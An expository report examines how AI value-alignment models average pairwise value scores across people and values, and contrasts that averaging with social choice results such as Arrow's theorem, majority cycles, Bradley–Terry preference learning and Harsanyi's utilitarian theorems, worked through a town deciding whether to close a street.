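# Averaging preferences across people and values: what the unweighted mean assumes and what social choice offers instead

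## The averaging rule and the terms it needs

Preference aggregation combines several people's preferences into a single preference for the group. Social choice theory studies the rules for doing this, from elections and committee votes to the calculations economists use to rank policies by their effect on everyone's welfare. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* traces the field to two eighteenth-century Frenchmen, Nicolas de Condorcet and Jean-Charles de Borda, who favoured rival ways of counting votes. The economist Kenneth Arrow gave the field its modern form around 1950, when he began to ask which conditions any method could satisfy instead of comparing particular voting methods.

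A single person faces a similar problem. Someone who cares about both safety and freedom has to reach one verdict even when the two conflict, and much of the same mathematics applies.

Researchers who try to make artificial intelligence act in accordance with human values must combine preferences across many people and across the many values each person holds. In some of their formal models, each person gives a number for how much better one state of the world is than another according to each value. The models then take the unweighted mean of these numbers over people and values. Using this mean is hard to justify because it relies on claims that economists and philosophers have disputed for decades.

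### Scores and their averages

*Value alignment* (Sierra, Osman and colleagues, 2021) describes the world as a set of states, with actions that lead from one state to another. A value is a standard by which an agent, human or software, prefers some states to others. For instance, someone who values gender equality prefers a state in which men and women earn the same to one in which women earn less.

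The model represents such preferences as numbers. For two states $x$ and $y$, an agent $i$ and a value $v$, the pairwise score $s_{i,v}(x,y)$ is a number from −1 to 1 that measures how much $i$, judging by $v$ alone, prefers $y$ to $x$. The score is positive if $y$ is better, negative if $y$ is worse, and 0 if the two are equally good. A score further from 0 means a stronger preference.

Each agent assigns its own scores, so two people can share a value and still score the same change differently. Sierra and colleagues illustrate this with a repeated game in which two players accumulate points, and give four formulas that a player might use for "equality". Suppose both players have 6 points, and in the next round the second gains 9 and the first gains none, so the totals go from (6, 6) to (6, 15). One formula measures the gap between the players as a share of the larger total and subtracts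 the new gap from the old, which gives 0 − 9/15 = −0.6. Another is labelled equality, but a player who uses it just prefers to have more. For the second player, it scores the same change at +0.6.

How should such numbers combine? Sierra and colleagues pose the problem with security and privacy: if an agent's score for a change is higher on security than on privacy, what is the agent's score on the two together? And if two agents differ on security, what is the score of the pair? They leave room for any function in each place, and then give the arithmetic mean as an instance. With $m$ values in the set $V$, agent $i$'s score over all of them is

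$$s_{i,V}(x,y)=\frac{1}{m}\sum_{v\in V}s_{i,v}(x,y).$$

With $n$ agents in the group $G$, the group's score on the single value $v$ is

$$s_{G,v}(x,y)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i\in G}s_{i,v}(x,y).$$

Averaging either result over whatever remains gives the double mean,

$$s_{G,V}(x,y)=\frac{1}{nm}\sum_{i\in G}\sum_{v\in V}s_{i,v}(x,y).$$

It makes no difference here whether one averages over values first or over people first, though with other rules it can.

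Sierra and colleagues claim very little for this formula. They call the mean a "trivial function that works well", meaning that the two routes give the same result, and add in a footnote that other kinds of average would do this too. In another footnote, they accept that their approach needs values that can be measured against each other, but they don't commit to any particular way of combining them. In the conclusion, they leave the combining functions to future work and list the best rule for a society among their open questions.

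Averaging had been one illustration in the earlier paper, but Barez and Torr (2023) made it the method in *Measuring Value Alignment*. They recast the model as a Markov decision process, a standard description of an agent that moves between states by choosing actions, and wrote the mean over values and the mean over agents directly into their account of how preferences combine. In their section on limitations, they list how to combine preferences from a diverse population as an unsolved difficulty, and grant that the choice between a utilitarian method, which looks to the total, and an egalitarian one can change the result profoundly. Both papers also average scores along sequences of states to grade the rules of conduct that produce them.

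This report follows Sierra and colleagues in using a positive score to mean that the second state is preferred, because that convention fits the examples in both their paper and Barez and Torr's. Barez and Torr write that a positive score favours the first state, but their own example of a self-driving car contradicts this. They give the step from "safe" to "unsafe" a change of −0.2 and the step from "unsafe" to "accident" a change of −0.4, and both numbers would have to be positive under their stated rule.

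### A street in a town

Suppose a town is considering closing a street to cars. The first state is the open street, as it is now, and the second is the closed street, so positive scores favour closing. Three residents judge the change by two values.

| | Safety | Freedom | Mean over values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | +0.9 | −0.1 | +0.40 |
| Ben | +0.2 | −0.4 | −0.10 |
| Chloe | +0.1 | −0.9 | −0.40 |
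| **Mean over people** | +0.40 | −0.467 | −0.033 |

Ana expects a far safer street with almost no loss of freedom for anyone. Chloe expects hardly any gain in safety and a serious loss of freedom, and Ben is mildly opposed. The personal means in the right-hand column add up to −0.1, and dividing by three gives −0.033. The two means in the bottom row, +0.400 and −0.467, also average to −0.033. Because this double mean is negative, the street stays open.

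All three residents think that closing the street would make it safer but take away some freedom. They disagree only about how much. Each resident gives one positive score and one negative score, so the decision depends entirely on the sizes of the scores, and a small change in them could reverse it. The six scores add up to −0.2. If Chloe had scored the loss of freedom at −0.6 instead of −0.9, the sum would have been +0.1 and the town would have closed the street.

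### Rankings, scores and Arrow's theorem

Much depends on sizes that people may state only roughly, which is a reason to question collecting them. The town could instead ask residents only which option they prefer.

Economists call information of that kind ordinal because it gives only the order of the options, like a list of runners in the order they finished. Cardinal information also gives the distances between them, like the runners' times. Arrow deliberately worked with ordinal preferences. Preferences may differ in strength, and that strength may even be measurable, but Arrow saw no way to say how strong one person's preference must be to outweigh another's. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow’s Theorem* (2014) quotes the argument that "it seems to make no sense to add the utility of one individual" to that of another. If that argument is right, the double mean is meaningless.

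Rankings also have problems, and Condorcet found the best-known one. Suppose one person ranks three options A, B, C from best to worst, a second ranks them B, C, A, and a third ranks them C, A, B. Two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. Majority voting on each pair therefore produces a cycle, and whichever option the group picks, a majority prefers another.

Arrow proved that no cleverer method avoids problems of this general kind. His proof relies on a few conditions that can also be used to judge any other rule for combining preferences.

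The Pareto condition requires that if everyone prefers one option to another, the group ranking does too. In the town, everyone prefers closing the street when judging by safety alone, so the group's safety ranking must put closing first. Ana disagrees with Ben and Chloe on the overall question, so the condition doesn't determine the group's overall ranking.

Anonymity requires that the group's decision not depend on who holds which preferences. If Ana and Chloe exchanged their scores, the town should reach the same decision. Arrow's theorem assumes only the weaker condition that there is no dictator, meaning no person whose every strict preference automatically becomes the group's. An anonymous rule for two or more people cannot have a dictator, so the theorem's limits on non-dictatorial methods also apply to anonymous ones.

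Independence of irrelevant alternatives requires the group's ranking of two options to depend only on how people rank those two. Borda's method, which gives each option points for its place on each ballot and adds them up, breaks this condition. Suppose one voter ranks four options A, B, C, D and two others rank them B, A, C, D, with four points for first place, down to one for last. B wins with 11 points to A's 10. If the first voter moves B from second place to last, B falls to 9 and A wins, although nobody has changed their mind about whether A is better than B. This gives the first voter a reason to misreport their ranking. The example also shows that converting ranks to numbers and averaging them doesn't avoid the problem.

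The last two conditions are that the rule must handle any combination of rankings people might hold, and that it must always produce a ranking, which may have ties but no cycles. Arrow's theorem is that, with three or more options, no rule that uses only people's rankings can meet these two conditions together with Pareto, independence and no dictator.

The difficulty disappears when there are only two options. The mathematician Kenneth May proved in 1952 that majority rule is in that case the only method that accepts every combination of votes, treats voters alike, treats the options alike and responds in the right direction when people change their votes. If the residents voted on the street as their personal means suggest, it would stay open by two votes to one. But Arrow's theorem applies as soon as the town adds a third option, such as closing the street at weekends. A model like that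 of Sierra and colleagues compares every state the world might reach, and there will nearly always be more than two.

The theorem also applies to values. If we rank the options separately by safety, freedom and privacy, no method can merge those rankings into an overall one while meeting the corresponding conditions. Whether those conditions are reasonable for values is open to dispute. The philosopher Susan Hurley argued that a moral value, unlike a person, allows only one ranking of a given set of options, so a method for weighing values need not handle every conceivable combination of rankings (her work is discussed in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy).

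Those who accept Arrow's theorem can give up one of its conditions or collect more information than rankings. Scores provide that extra information, which is the best reason for using them. The simple average satisfies the natural counterparts of several of Arrow's conditions. If everyone's overall score favours an option, so does the mean; no one is a dictator; and the group's score for two options depends only on individual scores for those two. Whether the results always form a ranking depends on whether the scores for different pairs are consistent with one another.

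Even when preferences include strength, the impossibility returns if each person's numbers are meaningful only on that person's own scale, as the economist Amartya Sen proved in 1970. To add preferences up, one must also be able to say whether a gain to Ana is larger than a loss to Chloe. Arrow rejected such comparisons, so anyone who takes the mean has to disagree with him and should explain why.

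### Four choices behind the mean

Whoever uses the simple average has already made four choices, and the formula displays none of them.

One question is what each score measures, since the mean can't be interpreted without knowing this. Ana's +0.9 might measure how strongly she feels, how much safer the street would become, or how confident she is that it would become safer at all. Sierra and colleagues let the score depend on how far each state has the properties relevant to the value, but don't specify the function that turns those properties into a number. Barez and Torr concede that their version ignores uncertainty and differing levels of confidence.

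The sum also assumes a common scale. Ana's +0.9 for safety and Chloe's −0.9 for freedom cancel exactly, which makes sense only if the gain Ana sees is as large as the loss Chloe sees. Limiting scores to between −1 and 1 does not guarantee this, because the definition does not fix how big a change counts as a 1. If Chloe scored more cautiously and halved both scores, to +0.05 and −0.45, her preferences would keep the same direction and proportions, but the double mean would move from −0.033 to +0.033 and the street would close.

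Equal weights are also a choice, and the formula uses them twice, giving each resident a third of the say and each value half. Anonymity is an argument for weighting people equally, but there is no comparable argument for values. A town wrongs nobody merely by caring more about safety than about freedom, and if it gave safety 54 per cent of the weight instead of 50, the result would again favour closing. Some later models drop the equal split. In *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), each agent weights values by their importance to that agent. *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (2024) makes a more basic objection, that averaging discards what people know about which values matter in which situations. For example, safety might reasonably count for more on a street outside a school than outside a warehouse.

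Finally, the mean does not reflect how gains and losses are distributed. Personal scores of +0.40, −0.10 and −0.40 have the same mean as −0.03, −0.03 and −0.04, but the first set describes a closure that would greatly help Ana and harm Chloe, while the second describes one that nobody minds much either way. Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, raises this objection to attempts to maximise preference satisfaction in general, which are "blind to considerations of distributive justice". One could respond by giving extra weight to large losses, or to people who are already badly off. The second option would require more information than the six scores, which record only changes and so don't show whether Ana, who stands to gain the most, is now the best or worst off of the three residents.

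## What a pairwise score records and when averaged scores form a ranking

Ana's overall score of +0.40 for closing the street could have come from several different procedures. She might have rated the street open and closed, then subtracted one rating from the other. A survey might have recorded only whether she preferred closing, or estimated the strength of her preference from how often she chose closing. All these procedures can produce scores between −1 and 1 that can be averaged, but only subtracting ratings guarantees that the averages rank the options.

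### Differences in utility

Suppose person $i$ gives every option $x$ a utility $u_i(x)$, a number for how good it is, and scores a pair by subtracting: $s_i(x,y)=u_i(y)-u_i(x)$. Such scores are additive, meaning that the score from $x$ to $z$ equals the score from $x$ to $y$ plus the score from $y$ to $z$. Averaging over $n$ people gives

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_i s_i(x,y)=\bar u(y)-\bar u(x),$$

where $\bar u$ is the mean utility. The group therefore prefers whichever option has the higher mean utility. Every option has one mean, and numbers can always be put in order, so the result is a ranking, possibly with ties.

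Suppose the town adds the option of closing the street only at weekends. Only differences between utilities matter, so we can set everyone's utility for the open street to 0.

| | Open | Weekends | Closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 0 | +0.30 | +0.40 |
| Ben | 0 | +0.10 | −0.10 |
| Chloe | 0 | −0.45 | −0.40 |
| **Mean** | 0 | −0.017 | −0.033 |

The last column repeats the residents' overall scores for closing. Chloe dislikes any closure, but she finds weekend closing slightly worse than full closure because the rule changes twice a week. On average, the residents rank the open street first, weekend closing second and full closure last.

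What if a researcher has only the pairwise scores and wants to know whether a utility lies behind them? Jiang, Lim and colleagues (2008), in *Statistical ranking and combinatorial Hodge theory*, give a test: go round any three options and add up the scores. Additive scores satisfy

$$s(x,y)+s(y,z)+s(z,x)=0.$$

Jiang and colleagues compare this to exchange rates. If changing pounds into euros, euros into dollars and dollars back into pounds leaves you with more than you started with, the rates don't reflect a single price for each currency. When people have compared every pair of options, passing the test on every three options proves that the scores are differences of one utility. When some comparisons are missing, the scores can pass on every three options that were all compared with each other and still be inconsistent around a longer loop, as in their example with six options.

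The group's total around a loop is the mean of its members' totals, so it is zero if every member's total is zero. Otherwise, the group's averages may form a cycle even when each member's own scores form a ranking.

Some theorists deny that preferences must pass this test. *Arrovian Aggregation of Convex Preferences* (Brandl and Brandt, 2017) uses a theory by Peter Fishburn that assigns a number to each pair of options without first giving each option a utility. These numbers are differences of a single utility only if preferences satisfy independence, which means that if you prefer one lottery to another, you still prefer it after the same third lottery is mixed into both. Experiments have repeatedly found people violating independence, so a score that isn't additive may describe someone's preferences accurately. However, averaging such scores no longer guarantees a ranking.

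Barez and Torr say in a footnote that preferences "might not necessarily be additive", and their conclusion lists additive preferences among the model's simplifications. But their definition of a score does not require additivity.

### Counting who prefers what

The town could record which of two options each resident prefers instead of asking for utilities, with +1 for the second option, −1 for the first, and 0 for indifference. The mean of these scores is the majority margin.

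With the utilities in the table, Ana and Ben prefer weekend closing to the open street. Ana and Chloe prefer full closure to weekend closing. Ben and Chloe prefer the open street to full closure. Each majority is two to one, a margin of 1/3, and together they form a cycle. Averaging the same three people's utilities gave a clear ranking.

The problem comes from using only signs, as the loop test shows. Around the loop from open to weekends to closed and back to open, Ana's signs are +1, +1 and −1, which add up to +1 instead of 0. Her preferences are consistent, but her small gain from weekends to full closure counts as much as her much larger gain from open to weekends. Ben's and Chloe's signs also add up to +1 around this loop, so the group's margins do too.

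If a person strictly ranks three options, their scores around the loop add up to either +1 or −1. The three margins in a cycle therefore add up to at most 1, so the weakest is at most 1/3. The town's cycle is as strong as a three-way cycle can be, but longer cycles can be stronger. If ten people rank ten options in the same circular order, each starting one place further along, nine out of ten prefer each option to the next one in the circle.

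McGarvey proved in 1953 that any pattern of majority wins and losses between pairs of options can arise from some group of voters, although a small group may not be able to produce it. *Tournaments not inducible by five voters* (2026) describes a pattern on 23 options, each beating exactly 11 others, that no five voters can produce. A theorem by Debord extends McGarvey's result to the sizes of the majorities. As *Impossibility theorems involving weakenings of expansion consistency and resoluteness in voting* (2022) states it, any set of whole-number margins can arise from some group of voters, provided the margins are all odd or all even (with a tie counting as even). These theorems don't show how often any of these patterns occurs.

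Brandl and Brandt give an example with 100 delegates and several proposals for a national budget. Proposal A beats B by 40 votes, B beats C by 10, and C beats A by 10. Jiang and colleagues' method finds the ranking that best fits such margins and measures how bad the fit is. It chooses the additive scores that minimize the sum of squared differences from the margins, and treats the remainder as cyclic. Here the scores are 10 for A, 0 for C and −10 for B. They account for only 20 of A's 40-vote lead over B, and leave a cycle in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A by 20 votes each. This cycle makes up two-thirds of the sum of the squared margins, so the ranking A, C, B deserves little trust.

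As with Arrow's theorem, values can take the place of voters. If Ana only ranked the three options by safety, by freedom and by quiet, and then preferred whichever option in each pair more values favoured, her preferences could form a cycle.

### Strengths inferred from choices

People often find it easier to choose between two things than to say how much better one is. Developers of language models rely on this when they ask people to compare two responses and then train the model on the choices. The usual assumption, known as the Bradley–Terry model, is that a person is more likely to choose the better option when the difference in utility is larger:

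$$P(y \text{ over } y')=\sigma\big(u(y)-u(y')\big),\qquad \sigma(t)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}.$$

The logistic curve $\sigma$ squashes differences of any size into a probability between 0 and 1. A difference of 0 gives 0.5, a difference of 1 gives about 0.73, and a difference of 4 gives 0.98. Doubling the difference to 8 barely raises the probability, because it is already close to its limit. (Doubling the probability and subtracting 1 turns it into a pairwise score between −1 and 1.)

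Suppose one person prefers $y$ to $y'$ by 4, and three people prefer $y'$ to $y$ by 1 each. The differences add up to +1 in favour of $y$, so $y$ has the higher mean utility. But the first person chooses $y$ with probability 0.982 and the others each choose it with probability 0.269. The mean is about 0.447, so $y'$ wins most of the comparisons. This result depends on how steep the curve is. If it were ten times gentler, it would be nearly straight over this range, the mean would be 0.506 and $y$ would win. A very steep curve gives nearly the same result as counting how many people prefer each option.

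With enough choices from one person, we can undo the squashing and recover that person's differences in utility. This doesn't work on the average of several people. If all four people preferred $y'$ by about 0.212, the mean probability of choosing $y$ would again be 0.447, but $y'$ would have the higher mean utility. In the original group, $y$ does. If each person makes only one comparison, we can't tell which kind of group we have, however many people like these we ask.

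The survey *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) explains that two populations can produce the same choice probabilities and have different mean utilities unless the curve relating utility differences to choice probabilities is a straight line. A straight line can only cover a limited range of differences, because probabilities have to stay between 0 and 1. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues, 2025) proves a related result. Under any continuous model of choice, with at least two options and two types of people, it is impossible to learn the ranking by mean utility from anonymous comparisons.

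In their example, one type of person gives short, medium and long summaries of a text utilities of 0, 1 and 4, a second gives them 4, 1 and 0, and a third gives them 0, 1 and 0. If the types are equally common, medium summaries have the lowest mean utility, 1 against 1.33 for each of the others. Yet under the logistic curve, the medium summary wins about 50.3 per cent of comparisons against either one. The curve compresses the strong preferences of the first two types, so the third type's mild preference for medium summaries decides the result. A language model trained on these comparisons by direct preference optimisation, a common method, would learn to favour medium summaries.

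Squashing can also produce cycles. If three people have the circular rankings from Condorcet's example, and each gives utilities of 2, 1 and 0 to their first, second and third choices, all three options have a mean utility of 1. The averaged logistic scores nonetheless form a cycle, with a margin of about 0.054 on each pair.

How much welfare could a group lose in this way? Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, compare the highest average utility available with the average utility of what a method selects. They let utilities run from 0 to 1 and multiply differences by a number $\beta$ before applying the logistic curve, so a larger $\beta$ means a steeper curve. If each person makes only one comparison and there are many options, no method can guarantee a ratio better than

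$$\frac{\beta}{2}\cdot\frac{1+e^{-\beta}}{1-e^{-\beta}}.$$

At $\beta=5$ this is about 2.5. In the proof, a small minority give one option a utility of 1 and every other option 0, while the majority give that option 0 and every other option a tiny positive utility. If that tiny utility is 0.01, a minority of about 2.5 per cent makes every option win exactly half its comparisons. The minority's option has about 2.5 times the mean utility of any other, but the data don't show which option it is. This is a worst case, and Gölz and colleagues also identify a voting method that never does worse than this bound.

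Collecting slightly more information can help. Halpern and colleagues describe models in which two comparisons from each person are enough to identify the mix of preferences in the population, if those preferences have a suitable structure. Asking people to pick the best of three options can also work under certain assumptions, and how long a person takes to choose can indicate how strongly they feel.

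Knowing who made each choice also helps in estimating average utility. Shirali and colleagues tested this by relabelling a set of chatbot conversations as if three types of people had judged them, one preferring long responses, one short and one medium. A model trained on anonymous choices to predict utility agreed with the true average in 89.6 per cent of test cases. When they trained it only on choices on which all three types agreed, the figure rose to 93.9 per cent. This works because, under the Bradley–Terry model, the odds that everyone prefers one response rather than the other depend on the sum of their differences in utility, and that sum also determines which response has the higher average. However, the method leaves many choices unused.

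### Equality in a taxed game

Scores that look alike can easily differ in kind, as the four formulas for equality in Sierra and colleagues' paper show. The game is a repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which two players each decide every round whether to cooperate or defect. Each gains 6 if both cooperate and 3 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gains 9 and the other player gains nothing. In the formulas, $x$ is a player's own running total, $y$ is the other player's, and $x'$ and $y'$ are the totals after the round.

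The formula that measures the gap between the players as a share of the larger total is additive, because each score is the difference between two utilities, where utility is the negative of the gap.

The formula for a player who just wants more scores a change from $x$ to $x'$ as $(x'-x)/\max\{x,x'\}$, which is not additive. Going from 1 to 2 and then from 2 to 4 scores 0.5 each time, for a total of 1, but going directly from 1 to 4 scores only 0.75. Averaging this formula over people can therefore produce a cycle. Suppose three players have totals of 1, 2 and 4 in one state, 2, 4 and 1 in the next, and 4, 1 and 2 in a third. Moving from each state to the next, and from the third back to the first, doubles two players' totals and reduces the other's from 4 to 1. Each move has a positive mean score of (0.5 + 0.5 − 0.75)/3, or about 0.083, even though three moves return everyone to their original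 totals. Scoring changes by differences in the logarithm of wealth would avoid this, since two doublings would cancel a fall from 4 to 1, but those scores can exceed the limit of 1.

A third formula multiplies the player's proportional gain by a measure of how equal the new totals are:

$$\left(1-\frac{|y'-x'|}{\max\{x',y'\}}\right)\cdot\frac{x'-x}{\max\{x',x\}}.$$

If the totals go from (6, 6) to (15, 6), with the player's own total first, the score is 0.4 × 0.6 = +0.24. Going back scores 1 × −0.6 = −0.6. The sizes differ because the formula counts equality only in the state the player arrives at. Even Fishburn's theory, which doesn't require additivity, requires the score to keep its size when we swap the options, though Fishburn was unsure whether to call this a convention or a testable hypothesis. The remaining formula takes half the player's proportional gain minus half the other player's.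 Swapping the states changes only the sign of its score, but the formula isn't additive.

Sierra and colleagues used these formulas to compare three tax rules.

| Gain in a round | No tax | Incremental tax | Fixed tax of one third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| 6 | 6 | 3 | 4 |
| 9 | 9 | 4 | 6 |

The simulations sampled 20,000 ten-round games for each setting and calculated one player's average score per round. In most settings, one player always took the same action while the other chose at random. The gap formula ranked the incremental tax first in all of these settings. The two intermediate formulas did so only when the unscored player always defected, and otherwise ranked the taxes equally. For a player who just wanted more, the ranking depended on how the two played. No tax came first and the incremental tax last when the scored player always cooperated, but all three options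 tied when the other player always cooperated. When both players chose at random, all three tied under every formula.

A fixed tax of one third shrinks both totals in the same proportion, so if the players start with nothing, it leaves the gap formula's scores unchanged. The other formulas also depend only on proportions, so it is hard to explain why having no tax beat the fixed tax for the player who wanted more, unless the players began with some money.

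The reported results give only the order of the taxes, and the differences between their scores can be tiny. Suppose the first player always cooperates and the second cooperates in five of the ten rounds. Without tax they finish with 30 and 75, a relative gap of 0.60. With the incremental tax they finish with 15 and 35, a relative gap of 0.57. The scores per round are then −0.060 and −0.057. The simulation also scores the taxes for one player at a time, so it doesn't test what happens when players with different formulas average their scores.

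### Averages along a path

Scoring a tax rule, or any other rule of conduct, involves a further average because the rule can lead to many sequences of states, or paths. Sierra and colleagues pool the steps from all paths and average their scores. Barez and Torr average the scores within each path first, then average the results across paths.

The two methods can give results with opposite signs. Suppose one path has a single step that scores +1, and another has three steps that score −0.5 each. Pooling gives (1 − 1.5)/4 = −0.125, so the rule appears harmful. Averaging within paths first gives (1 − 0.5)/2 = +0.25, so it appears beneficial. Pooling weights each path by its number of steps, while averaging within paths first weights all paths equally. If the paths are equally likely, there is a good case for weighting them equally. The methods agree when all paths have the same length, as they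 do in the version that Sierra and colleagues propose for practical calculations and use in the tax simulation.

Both methods divide by the number of steps, so the same change can score differently if it is made in stages. If the town closes the street in one step, the residents' mean score is −0.033. If it closes the street at weekends first and completely a year later, the two steps score −0.017 each, and so does their average. Closing in stages appears half as bad, although the residents end up with the same closed street.

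Adding the scores without dividing would give −0.033 either way. With additive scores, the intermediate states on a path cancel out, so the sum is the difference in utility between the start and the end. *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* uses a sum for a different purpose. Its running example is a road trip, where each stretch of road contributes its own amount to a value and the trip's score is the total, so two routes to the same destination can deserve different scores. In the town, a sum of that kind would have to count how good the street is during each year of the plan. The residents' scores for changes from one state to another don't include that information unless someone also specifies how long each state lasts.

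## Averaging over people: the argument for adding up and for equal weights

Averaging additive scores is one of many ways to rank the options. The town could instead multiply its residents' utilities, or judge each option by the resident who does worst under it. The best-known argument for adding utilities is in the economist John Harsanyi's *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility* (1955). Its premises are about how people and groups should choose between gambles, and none explicitly involves addition.

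### From gambles to a weighted sum

Harsanyi assumed that each person's preferences over lotteries satisfy the axioms of expected utility theory, which John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern set out in the 1940s. A lottery is a list of possible outcomes with a probability for each. The axioms require a person to rank all lotteries without cycles and to satisfy independence, the condition on mixed lotteries that Fishburn's theory omits. They also rule out treating any outcome as so good or so bad that any chance of it, however small, would decide the person's choice.

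For anyone who meets these requirements, there is a utility function such that the person always prefers the lottery with the higher expected utility. Expected utility is the sum of the outcomes' utilities, each multiplied by its probability. A person's choices between gambles therefore show how far apart the options are, as well as their order. Ana's utilities were 0 for the open street, 0.30 for weekend closing and 0.40 for full closure. If they are of this kind, she is indifferent between weekend closing for certain and a gamble with a 75 per cent chance of full closure and a 25 per cent chance of the open street, because 0.75 × 0.40 = 0.30. Her unit is arbitrary, since multiplying all her utilities by ten would describe the same choices.

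Harsanyi also assumed that the group's preferences satisfy these axioms. His remaining premise was a Pareto condition for lotteries. In the stronger form now usual, if everyone finds one lottery at least as good as another, the group does too, and if at least one person also finds it strictly better, the group finds it strictly better.

The group must therefore rank lotteries by a weighted sum of its members' utilities. *Harsanyi’s Utilitarian Theorems without Tears* (Gustafsson and Kowalczyk 2025) gives a proof for two people that shows where the addition comes from. Suppose the town can give Ana and Chloe separate benefits. Let each person's utility run from 0 for their worst outcome to 1 for their best, and write $U(a,c)$ for the group's utility when Ana is at $a$ and Chloe is at $c$, with $U(0,0)=0$.

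The town can use a coin in two ways. It can give Ana $a$ and Chloe $c$ on heads, and leave both at 0 on tails. Or it can give Ana $a$ and Chloe 0 on heads, and Ana 0 and Chloe $c$ on tails. Either way, Ana has a half chance of $a$ and Chloe has a half chance of $c$, so both are indifferent between the two lotteries. By the Pareto condition the group is indifferent too, and because it goes by expected utility,

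$$\tfrac12U(a,c)+\tfrac12U(0,0)=\tfrac12U(a,0)+\tfrac12U(0,c).$$

Therefore $U(a,c)=U(a,0)+U(0,c)$. Now, an outcome with utility $a$ is worth as much to Ana as a lottery that gives her best outcome with probability $a$ and otherwise her worst. If Chloe stays at 0 throughout, the group must value the two equally, so $U(a,0)=a\,U(1,0)$. The same reasoning applies to Chloe, and

$$U(a,c)=w_A\,a+w_C\,c,\qquad w_A=U(1,0),\quad w_C=U(0,1).$$

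A group that follows expected utility theory values a coin toss at the probability-weighted average of the values of its outcomes. If the group also satisfies the Pareto condition, its utility for each outcome must be a weighted sum of its members' utilities.

The proof assumes that the town can change one person's outcome without affecting the other's. Harsanyi relied on this condition without stating it, and Karni and Weymark (2024) make it explicit in *Impartiality and Relative Utilitarianism*. For each person, there must be two lotteries between which only that person has a preference. Without this condition, the group's utility is still a weighted sum, but more than one set of weights may fit.

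The theorem also takes the probabilities as given and assumes that everyone shares them. Philippe Mongin showed in the 1990s that when people differ in their beliefs as well as their tastes, a group cannot in general satisfy both expected utility theory and the Pareto condition, as Peitler and Schlag (2024) recall in *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation*. In the town, Ana expects closing the street to make it far safer, while Chloe expects hardly any gain. Their scores therefore reflect both what they want and what they believe, but Harsanyi's argument justifies adding up only what they want.

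### What equal weights require

The theorem does not fix the weights, and different weights can put different options first while satisfying all of Harsanyi's premises. Suppose the residents' utilities for the town's three options do come from gambles, and the town gives Ana a weight of 17, Ben 12 and Chloe 14. Weekend closing then scores 17 × 0.30 + 12 × 0.10 − 14 × 0.45 = 0. Full closure also scores 0, so both tie with the open street. Raising only Ana's weight to 18 puts full closure first, raising only Ben's to 13 puts weekend closing first, and raising only Chloe's to 15 puts the open street first.

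We can always make every weight equal to 1 by multiplying each person's utilities by that person's weight and treating the results as the new utilities. Because the units were arbitrary, this changes neither anyone's preferences nor the group's ranking, so equality of this sort is only a matter of notation.

A meaningful claim of equal weight needs a further premise about when one person's gain counts for as much as another's. If we can compare levels of welfare between people, Gustafsson and Kowalczyk show that it is enough to treat two outcomes as equally good when they differ only in who has which level. An outcome with Ana at level $s$ and Ben at level $t$ is then as good as the reverse, so

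$$u_A(s)+u_B(t)=u_A(t)+u_B(s).$$

Rearranging this shows that a move from $s$ to $t$ changes Ana's utility by exactly as much as it would change Ben's.

Karni and Weymark use strength of preference instead of levels. They assume that if two people have opposite and equally strong preferences between two lotteries, and everyone else is indifferent, the group must be indifferent too. In a weighted sum, where $d$ is the strength of each preference, this means $w_A d-w_C d=0$, so the two weights are equal. If the town took its residents' scores at face value as measures of strength, Ana's +0.40 for full closure and Chloe's −0.40 would cancel, and the street would stay open because of Ben's −0.10.

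But the case for equal weights depends on justifying the scale used to compare how strong different people's preferences are. Karni and Weymark use a scale that runs from each person's worst option to their best, and they present this choice as an ethical judgement because the preferences themselves don't determine it. Peitler and Schlag derive an equal-weight sum on the same kind of scale. They keep Harsanyi's premises, add anonymity, and relax independence of irrelevant alternatives, so that other options can provide context for how much is at stake.

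Weights could also come from bargaining. Treutlein (2023), in *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds*, considers agents who act separately and cannot communicate. They must all maximise the same weighted sum to reach an outcome where no one can be made better off without making someone else worse off. Treutlein opposes setting the weights by rescaling everyone's utilities with a formula, because some agents could end up worse off than with no compromise, and prefers to derive the weights from a theory of bargaining. This approach suits partners who are free to leave, but it suits the town less well, because a resident who would lose little if talks failed could hold out for better terms, and that is a poor reason to give anyone more say over a street.

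### Choosing without knowing who you are

Harsanyi had published a separate argument in 1953 that starts from impartiality. In the street example, an observer must choose between the open and the closed street knowing that they have an equal chance of becoming Ana, Ben or Chloe, with that resident's tastes as well as circumstances. He proposed that the morally better option is the one a rational observer would prefer in this position.

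A rational observer maximises expected utility. Harsanyi also required sympathy, in the sense that an observer who was certain to become Ana would share Ana's preferences over lotteries. Two expected-utility functions that represent the same preferences can differ only in their zero and their unit, so the observer's utility for being Ana under option $x$ must be $k_A u_A(x)+m_A$, where $k_A$ is positive. With an equal chance of being each of the three, the observer's expected utility is

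$$\tfrac13\sum_i\big(k_i\,u_i(x)+m_i\big).$$

The constants $m_i$ are the same for every option and drop out of comparisons, which leaves a weighted sum of the residents' own utilities.

Equal chances don't guarantee equal weights, because the factors $k_i$ remain. These depend on how the observer compares what is at stake in being Ana with what is at stake in being Chloe. If every $k_i$ is 1, the residents' utilities for full closure add up to −0.10 and the observer keeps the street open. If $k_A$ is 1.3 and the others are 1, the total is 0.52 − 0.10 − 0.40 = +0.02 and the observer closes it. So this argument, too, needs a way of comparing one person's gains with another's before it can support the simple average.

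The philosopher John Rawls used a similar device in *A Theory of Justice* (1971) and came to a very different conclusion. Rawls's parties also choose without knowing their place in society, but they may not use probabilities, and they pick the arrangement whose worst position is best (the maximin rule). Rawls held that they had no grounds for treating all positions as equally likely, and that a choice that could have intolerable results for one's whole life called for caution. Harsanyi replied in 1975 that nobody could live by such a rule. Under it, someone in New York would have to turn down a much better job in Chicago because the plane there might crash.

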